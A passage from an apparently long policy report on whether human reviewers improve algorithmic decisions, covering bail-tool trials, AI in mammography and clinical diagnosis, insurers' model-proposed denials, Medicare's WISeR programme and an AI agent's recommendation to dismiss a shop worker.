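This exceeds the model's own accuracy only if $(1-p)b > p(1-a)$, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. That gets harder as models improve, because she has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a correct proposal to a wrong one. The reviewer and model together can more easily be more accurate than the reviewer alone. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the caseworker in the example decides more accurately with the proposals than without them as long as the model is right more than 70% of the time.

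An agency should compare the decisions of a person using the model with those of a person working alone if it is deciding whether to buy the model, or with those of the model alone if it is deciding whether to keep its reviewers.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

The first field experiment to randomise whether judges saw a risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor bail tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout gave the defendant's scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. In every case the judge had a police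 officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers added details about the defendant's job or family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Judges who saw the recommendation decided in line with it about 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% for judges who had not seen it. On balance, seeing the recommendation brought roughly one decision in 18 into line with it. Judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, so it did not make them harsher overall.

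Measuring errors was harder. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment makes the groups with and without the printout comparable. Suppose judges release 750 of 1,000 defendants in each group, and 150 are rearrested with the printout and 160 without it. The printout has prevented ten wrong releases. It has also prevented ten needless bail orders, because both groups should contain the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble, and judges released 600 of them with the printout but only 590 without it.

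In the real data, the printout made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error. When judges working without the printout disagreed with the tool, the tool's recommendation was stricter in about two-thirds of cases.

Whether the unaided judges or the tool alone did better depends on how bad a needless bail order is considered to be. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judges clearly preferable if a needless order counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judges were preferable even if a needless order counts as only 0.35 times as bad as a new offence. The tool alone was never clearly preferable, even when the researchers counted one error as a hundred times worse than the other. The best rule they found for when to show judges the recommendation was to show it only for defendants with high scores on every risk,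 which lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

Those figures come from about 40% of the trial's cases. Effects on decisions were somewhat clearer in the final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without bail with the printout and 58% without it. Yet 28% of defendants in the printout group were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either.

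Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the tool was bad at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect prediction could have prevented little crime. An agency could face the same problem if its model perfectly predicted which claimants would miss appointments but stopping their benefits didn't make them attend.

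### The few judges who beat an algorithm

The trial compared judges as a group. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but they also studied the 10% who did better. Their data come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. There were 62 judges, so only about six did better.

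Judges differ in how many people they are willing to release, and a strict judge will see fewer missed court dates and rearrests than a lenient one without being any better at predicting them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that any remaining difference reflected which defendants were released. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

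The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. An agency that monitored only override rates would not have identified these judges. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

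The successful judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the defendant's address, details of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predicted a lot. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the successful judges put far more importance on mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race.

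This gives some support to the argument from unusual facts. Facts outside the model can improve a decision, but most of the judges who had those facts used them badly. Better selection or training might help, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. An agency could also restrict overrides to reviewers with a good record, but it would need a way to establish that record. Courts eventually learn whether a released defendant returned to court, whereas an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct doesn't learn whether it was right unless somebody investigates the case again.

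The judges in Dane County did better than their tool, while most judges in the other city did worse than theirs. The results probably differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the tool's recommendations as they stood, so a tool that called for bail too readily counted as making many errors. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in strictness between the judges and the algorithm, and tested only how well each ranked defendants by risk. The city's algorithm was also good at this, about as good as more sophisticated machine-learning models. Whether a reviewer improves on a model therefore depends a good deal on the model and on where the institution sets its threshold.

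### Mammograms and the allocation of attention

The best evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial there, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI system never cleared a woman by itself.

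*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Slightly fewer cancers showed up between screening rounds with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, although the difference could be due to chance. This comparison matters because the AI system sends most images to a single reader, which could lead to more missed cancers that show up between rounds.

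Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show which change improved detection.

MASAI had no group in which the AI system worked alone, but another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers in that trial than two radiologists, the standard method, while AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results counted as no worse than the standard method. The case for keeping the radiologist is therefore fairly modest on detection, though a full comparison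 would also have to count false alarms.

Experiments using test cases instead of live screening show that AI can mislead radiologists. In the experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier, very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%. Sánchez also describes a study of ten British readers in which the AI system failed to flag some cancers. The readers caught 71% of those cancers alone but only 39% with the system, apparently because they were reassured when it flagged nothing.

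These findings are compatible with the success of MASAI. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than in real screening. In the formula above, a low $b$ does little damage if $p$ is close to 1, but a lot when the model is often wrong, or wrong about one particular group of people.

Showing radiologists a prediction may achieve less than allocating readers did in MASAI. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient. In later work on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that letting the model decide selected cases and leaving the others to people was valuable, but that also showing those people the model's predictions added almost nothing. Fact-checking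 is very different from imposing sanctions, but the result suggests that institutions may gain more from deciding which cases need a person than from giving every reviewer a recommendation.

### Physicians who consult language models

A mammogram score is a number with a few marks on an image, whereas a language model's diagnosis comes with an argument for it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half used the usual reference sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. Independent raters scored the physicians' reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

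The physicians must have discarded many good answers or never obtained them, given the arithmetic at the start of this section. The trial did not establish why. They may have asked poor questions, or settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. If so, the problem was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The result is also compatible with a modest benefit of up to eight points, and it comes from written cases and a model that newer ones have long surpassed.

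Another trial tested the opposite danger by giving some physicians flawed advice from a language model. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and they could choose whether to consult the model. Some received its ordinary advice, while for the others the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The physicians given flawed advice reasoned less accurately, so the training did not fully protect them. The trial cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had taken the course.

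Physicians may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI systems. In one experiment, the same incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Telling reviewers to distrust computers is therefore less likely to solve the problem. Advice misleads them when they are uncertain and cannot easily check it.

Individual reviewers also can't see how a model performs across thousands of cases. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could ignore any alert, but each saw only a few patients at a time, and there was no alert to override when the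 model missed a case.

### What happens across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI teams with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that teams did best on creative tasks, such as producing text and images, but that AI alone did better than teams at making decisions. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?*, the decision tasks included identifying fake videos, forecasting demand and diagnosing illness.

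An average like this is a weak guide to any particular workflow, and it depends on how researchers ran the experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, argues that participants had too little chance to learn. People who find out the right answer after each case can learn when the AI system is reliable and when they are. Consistent with this argument, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laypeople predicted reoffending relatively well in a study that gave them immediate feedback, and considerably worse in studies that did not.

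Reviewers of adverse decisions rarely get that feedback. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit finds out only if the claimant appeals and someone tells the caseworker the result. The reply's criticism of the experiments is fair, but conditions in many government offices are probably closer to those in the experiments than to the learning environment recommended in the reply.

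Later reviews have tended to assess tasks separately instead of averaging across them. Sánchez concludes that AI helped clinicians with well-defined detection tasks, but not with open-ended diagnosis. For courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report laboratory evidence that people given algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm, much like the caseworker in the example. They also cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with small falls in imprisonment and reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial, which had a much stronger design, found no such benefit.

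Averages can mislead even within mammography. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three trials and reports a 13% rise in detection, with a range from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The researchers advise against using the pooled figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

### Skills after regular use

These comparisons all assume that a person's unaided ability is fixed, but using a model may change it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

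A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, examined colonoscopies performed without the software at four Polish centres, before and after they introduced it into routine practice. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points is large for such a short period, but the study was not randomised. The patients examined without the software may have changed, or the season may have affected the results. The study also can't show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and treats this study as an early signal.

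If the effect is real, it weakens human review in a way that a short trial would miss. The reviewer contributes mainly by noticing when the model is wrong, which requires the same skill she may be losing. The effect would also distort later comparisons. An agency that tested its caseworkers without the model after two years of regular use might find them much worse than the model and conclude that it no longer needed them, even though using the model had caused part of the gap.

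### From court scores to written arguments

The court findings may not carry over to language models that write the decision, partly because these models could leave the reviewer less to add. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm by using facts it didn't have. A language model could read the same report those judges read, including the notes on mental health and the officer's warnings. Even the best judges might find little to correct if the model weighed this information well. But if it gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, as the weaker judges did, the mistake would be in a document that seemed to cover all the relevant facts.

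A written argument also takes longer to check. A radiologist can look at a marked area on an image and see whether anything is there. A doctor checking a diagnosis that comes with a page of reasoning has to repeat much of that reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI helped in mammography and colonoscopy but not in the GPT-4 trial, although nobody has tested the explanation directly.

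Disagreeing with a complete draft may also be harder than disagreeing with a printout. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that people can treat a recommendation as a default as well as information, for instance when a doctor fears the consequences of departing from it. A judge in Dane County could put the printout aside and decide as usual, but a reviewer who rejects a drafted refusal has to write a replacement. The small effect of the printout is therefore weak evidence that a complete draft would have a small effect.

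A language model can have more influence on reviewers without making their decisions worse. If it is more accurate than they are, they would do better by following it more often, as the physicians with GPT-4 could have done. A draft that quotes a pay slip and shows where to find it may even be easier to check than a score alone. A weak score did not improve bail decisions, but that is not good evidence that a much better model would also fail.

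Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the Dane County cases. They gave it the same facts as the risk tool and asked for a decision with a detailed explanation. Like the tool, it recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judges imposed it. But Llama 3 is an old model, and it was not given the police officer's account. No judge read its explanations, so the test could not show whether they would have been persuasive.

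The trial with planted errors addresses that question more directly, because physicians read a language model's flawed advice before deciding. However, they could work on a case before consulting the model, or not consult it at all, whereas a caseworker who opens a file that already contains a drafted refusal doesn't have that choice.

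## Insurance coverage for medical care: clinicians who sign model-proposed denials

Health insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they will pay for a treatment only if they approve it in advance. Doctors or nurses usually sign the refusals. They have the training and formal authority to disagree with a model. But an insurer can take away most of that freedom by giving them more cases than they have time to read, and it has a reason to do so if it profits from refusals.

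### Cigna's batches and UnitedHealth's forecasts

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the software only matched codes for cheap, routine items, and that the review came after treatment, so it denied nobody care. Reviewing claims after treatment limits the harm, but patients could still have to pay the bill.

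Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who signs fifty refusals with one click would have signed a different fifty just as readily, so by the counterfactual test the software determined those outcomes. The speed of the process was enough to produce rubber-stamping, even though the software was very simple and offered no persuasive reasons for a doctor to defer to.

The dispute over UnitedHealth is about pressure on staff rather than speed. Its tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in November 2023, claiming that the company used these estimates to stop paying against the advice of the patients' doctors, and that it told staff to keep stays within 1% of the estimate. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across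 many patients, staff would have more room in any single case, but anyone who extended one stay would have to shorten another. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

In early 2025 federal judges let parts of the lawsuits against both companies go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews were genuine. Both cases depend partly on plan documents in which the insurers said that medical staff would make these decisions. If a court finds that signing without an examination breaks that promise, patients could enforce real review under their contracts, without a law on AI. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post, gives 29 April 2026 as UnitedHealth's deadline for handing over tens of thousands of documents about nH Predict. Internal documents are the most likely to show what happened to staff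 who departed from the estimate.

### How a request moves through WISeR

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and people with disabilities, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. A private technology company handles the requests in each state.

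Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor or clinic sends a request with supporting records either to the contractor or to the regional company that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the contractor. The contractor first checks that the patient and the procedure fall within the programme. It can dismiss a request with missing or invalid details without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. It then uses "enhanced technology" and its clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, and should answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.

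The contractor can approve a request without involving a clinician, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. A clinician must review a request before the contractor can refuse it. WISeR therefore follows the cautious design in which a model may grant requests but not refuse them. This design works only if the clinicians examine the cases the model does not approve.

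If a prior authorization request is refused, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask for a *peer-to-peer review*, a discussion with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. If the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and only then can anyone appeal. The doctor can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and let the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. In that case the doctor has 45 days to supply the medical records. If none arrive, the claims processor denies payment without any clinician having to consider the patient's condition.

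The claims processors formally approve or deny every claim, but they must follow the contractor's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) therefore concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors. GAO's legal decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), held that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. The processor issues the final denial without exercising any judgement, so the contractor's clinician is the last person who has to consider the patient's medical need before an appeal.

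CMS describes that clinician's job differently in two documents. Its FAQ says that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation against coverage. The guide tells the contractor to have a clinician review the request and "confirm" that it fails the coverage criteria. A clinician has to form a view of the patient to make a recommendation, but may start from a conclusion already on the screen when confirming one. Either kind of review could satisfy the guide's wording.

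### What the contractors' pay rewards

CMS pays a contractor for each refusal that stands. It starts from what Medicare typically spends when it covers the procedure in that area, leaving out the patient's share. It then deducts a percentage for the savings that ordinary Medicare reviews were already making in 2025, and the contractor receives a quarter of the rest, adjusted for quality:

$$P = 0.25 \times B \times (1-d) \times q$$

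Here $B$ is Medicare's typical spending on the procedure, $d$ is the share of claims for it that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and $q$ is 1, 0.95 or 0.9 depending on the contractor's quality score. If the procedure typically costs Medicare $2,000 and $d$ is 10%, the contractor earns $450 for a refusal with a good quality score, $405 for a refusal with the worst score, and nothing for an approval.

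CMS argues that other terms discourage wrongful refusals. The contractor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins, or if an appeal succeeds later. It also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission and can be paid only once per patient, however many times the doctor resubmits. These terms work when the doctor persists, but if the doctor or patient gives up, a wrong refusal earns the contractor as much as a correct one. If half of all wrongly refused requests ended that way, a wrong refusal would earn $225 on average before the cost of further reviews, which is still more than an approval earns.

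CMS also audits the contractors' accuracy and can remove one that is often wrong, but the ordinary penalty is mild. A contractor that fell from the best quality band to the worst could recover its lost income by issuing about 11% more denials that are not overturned.

The companies that normally process Medicare claims have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing a claim whatever the result. Before the launch, the American Medical Association warned CMS that paying companies by the volume of services they deny created a "clear risk" of refusing necessary care. The health department, which includes CMS, told GAO that WISeR did not change Medicare's coverage rules. GAO agreed but found that results could still change, because different companies would be applying the rules, using new technology and being paid differently.

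All this concerns the company's income, and the guide does not specify how a contractor must pay its clinicians. A clinician on a fixed salary with a light caseload might not be affected by the incentive. But the company could pass the incentive on without mentioning money, for instance by hiring too few people or by questioning only those who approve a lot.

The exemption scheme is some evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that contractors only try to maximise refusals. Contractors must exempt from review any doctor or clinic that has made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. They may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. According to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, the contractor in Washington set it at 80% and granted exemptions for a year. A company trying only to maximise refusals would be unlikely to exempt clinics where it was refusing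 up to one request in five. However, the exemptions also saved the company money, because it no longer had to pay to review the requests it would have approved, which earned it nothing.

### Refusals and delays in the first year

Most of the public evidence comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages of them in September. They show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved.

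Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of WISeR requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Private Medicare plans (Medicare Advantage) often approve more than 90%. That comparison is unfair to WISeR, because those plans review many kinds of care, while CMS chose WISeR's procedures because they were open to abuse. Doctors new to the process may also have sent incomplete records.

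The rise from 62% to 84% means that physicians' review led to approval of 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first. If the physicians were checking the software's proposals before any refusal went out, they rejected more than half of the proposed denials, which is far from rubber-stamping. If they came in only after a refusal and a resubmission, the figures reflect less well on the clinicians who signed the first refusals, though new records could explain some of the reversals. The percentages alone don't show which of these happened.

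Delays are easier to document. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote in a feedback survey that patients waiting for procedures to relieve pain were calling them in tears. Those comments come from people who chose to complain, so they describe what happened to some patients but can't be used to estimate how many were affected.

Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages in October. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters among them in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March:

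| Contractor | What CMS raised | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old | Took "full responsibility" and said most causes were resolved |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and refusal patterns that "raise questions" | None released |
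| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None released |

Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost treatment they needed. A blank letter may come from a software fault after a careful review. But the guide requires a detailed explanation with every refusal, and a doctor who receives none can't tell what the clinician objected to or which record to send next.

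Hanson also reports an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The state's hospital association ran the survey and has an interest in the result, but CMS also found that Virtix was too slow. CMS later made the contractor submit a corrective plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). That finding concerned speed, not the accuracy of the software.

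Approval requirements also burden some patients who have not been denied care. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News story, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. His clinic then asked him to make a third visit to fill in a form about how he felt.

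WISeR's main safeguard, clinician review of refusals, does nothing for patients like these because nobody has to sign off on a delay. To a patient in pain, a delay can feel much the same as a refusal. While a request waits, the patient goes without treatment or the doctor treats her with no assurance of payment. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that, until it was, the company would approve every request automatically. This made approval the default, which favoured patients but meant that CMS would not get the screening it had hired the company to do.

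In April, CMS itself postponed two of the planned procedures, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare.

### What is known about the clinicians' work

CMS has answered critics mainly by pointing to the clinicians who sign the denials. The strength of that answer depends on how long the clinicians spend on each case, what information they see and how often they reject the software's recommendation.

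The guide sets no minimum time per case. Neither EFF's account of the September records nor Hanson's account of the October letters gives the number of clinicians, so the time available for each refusal can only be estimated roughly, by assuming a number. Two contractors together refused 20,000 requests in three months, or about 340 per working day. If twenty clinicians had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had 28 minutes for each refusal. Two clinicians would have had less than three minutes.

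CMS asks doctors to send the contractors recent notes, test results, the history of earlier treatments and the reasons for the request. A clinician who reads all this is much better informed than Cigna's doctors were, or than the Dutch civil servant who got a risk score with no explanation. However, the guide does not specify whether the clinician must open these records or may rely on a summary that the software has prepared. This is a serious omission, because the Department of Veterans Affairs made wrong decisions from incomplete summaries.

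Least is known about how often clinicians disagree with the software. The guide contains no instruction for contractors to record what the software proposed and what the clinician then decided, so there may be no override rate to publish. It is also unclear whether the clinician sees a score, a list of unmet criteria or a finished refusal letter. EFF says that little is known about how the contractors' systems work.

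Members of Congress have asked how often peer-to-peer review overturns a refusal, and CMS said it would reply to Congress directly (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In their June letter, the members complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the programme (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). A high reversal rate would suggest that the clinicians who first refused were missing things, but a low rate would be harder to interpret, because doctors may only ask for a peer-to-peer discussion when they have the time.

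The exemptions will also make later refusal rates harder to interpret. For example, a contractor might refuse 300 of 1,000 requests. If it then exempts clinics that account for 400 of the requests and 40 of the refusals, it will refuse 260 of the remaining 600. Its refusal rate rises from 30% to 43%, although its clinicians have not changed how they judge cases.

### Which laws regulate the quality of review

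KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (May 2026) surveys federal and state protections for both approval before treatment (prior authorization) and the review of bills afterwards. A law limited to prior authorization would not cover a process like Cigna's, which dealt with bills.

State laws differ mainly in how much they specify about the reviewer. Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI system as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. California requires a licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issue to make the decision, and any AI tool used must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas goes further in restricting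 the technology and bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly".

These state rules would apply differently to a doctor who signed a batch of fifty refusals with one click. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the doctor's signature was a second basis for the decision. In California, it would have to show that a competent clinician had actually made the decision and that the software had considered more than a pair of codes. The batch would plainly break Arizona's rule, because nobody reviewed the cases individually. It would probably break the Texas rule too, because the software picked out the requests to refuse, although the insurer might reply that the software only flagged them and the doctor refused them.

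Arizona and California therefore come closest to regulating the quality of review, Arizona through how the reviewer must judge and California through who judges and on what information. But an Arizona medical director who opens each file for ten seconds has arguably reviewed it individually, and an inspector would need time logs or a re-review of a sample of cases to prove that the director had not exercised independent judgement. None of these four provisions sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to record how often reviewers reject the software's proposal.

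State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans and employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules. For Medicare Advantage, CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review any denial on medical grounds. It has told plans that an algorithm may assist, but the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. As with California's similar rule, a signature can look like compliance even when the clinician hasn't properly reviewed the case.

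WISeR operates in Arizona and Texas, but their laws regulate private insurance. CMS sets the rules for WISeR's clinicians and designed the contractors' pay. Congress could change the rules or the pay, and has come close to stopping the programme. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The spending bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that has kept WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

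## Discipline at work and in universities: proving who decided

In the summer of 2026, a small shop in San Francisco dismissed a worker on the recommendation of an AI manager. Andon Labs, the AI research company behind the shop, published an account of how it happened. The company had opened the shop, Andon Market, in April 2026 to test whether an AI agent could run a real business. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It had $100,000 and a company credit card, and was responsible for hiring and managing the staff.

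The headline of Perrigo's (2026) August report for TIME, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributed the firing to the model. Legally, Luna could not fire anyone, because Andon Labs employs the shop's workers. At the launch, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026).

### How Andon Market dismissed a worker

Luna had written a staff handbook before the worker started. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by the technology publication The Decoder, adds that the shop once opened 68 minutes late as a result, and that Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals.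 *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also reports that the worker bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission.

Luna didn't apply its own rule because the handbook was no longer in its memory. Andon Labs eventually asked it to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as formal. A researcher then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week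 improvement plan.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

Accounts of the earlier warnings conflict. Stan writes that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary on Andon Labs' research at this shop and a café in Stockholm, says that the AI managers forgave all 27 late arrivals without warning anyone. The two accounts may cover different periods, or one may count friendly reminders as warnings. The difference matters because Luna moved from a warning to dismissal just after the researcher mentioned earlier warnings. Depending on whether the written warning existed, the researcher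 either filled a gap in the agent's memory or supplied a false premise for the dismissal. A reviewer could have settled the point by finding the document.

### Who determined the outcome

The counterfactual test gives a different answer at each step.

| Step | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|
| Luna let the lateness pass | A manager who followed the handbook would have given a written warning after the third late arrival |
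| The lab asked Luna to find the rules and consider the worker's fit | Luna would have gone on forgiving the lateness, at least for a while |
| A researcher mentioned earlier warnings | Luna would have recommended a warning |
| Luna recommended dismissal | Unclear |
| People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | The worker would have kept the job |

The test mainly asks whether the lab would still have dismissed the worker if Luna had stood by its first proposal, another warning. This is unclear, because Andon Labs' statements support both answers. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing TIME, reports that the lab's managers intervene only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. A warning would have been neither, so under that policy the worker would have stayed, and Luna's recommendation determined the outcome. But co-founder Lukas Petersson also said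 that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", and someone at the lab had raised the question of fit, which suggests that people there already leaned towards dismissal.

LobsterBlog goes further, saying the manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. The prompts quoted in the press do not amount to an instruction, but asking whether someone is the right fit, straight after pointing to a rule that provides for dismissal, is hardly neutral. Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision.

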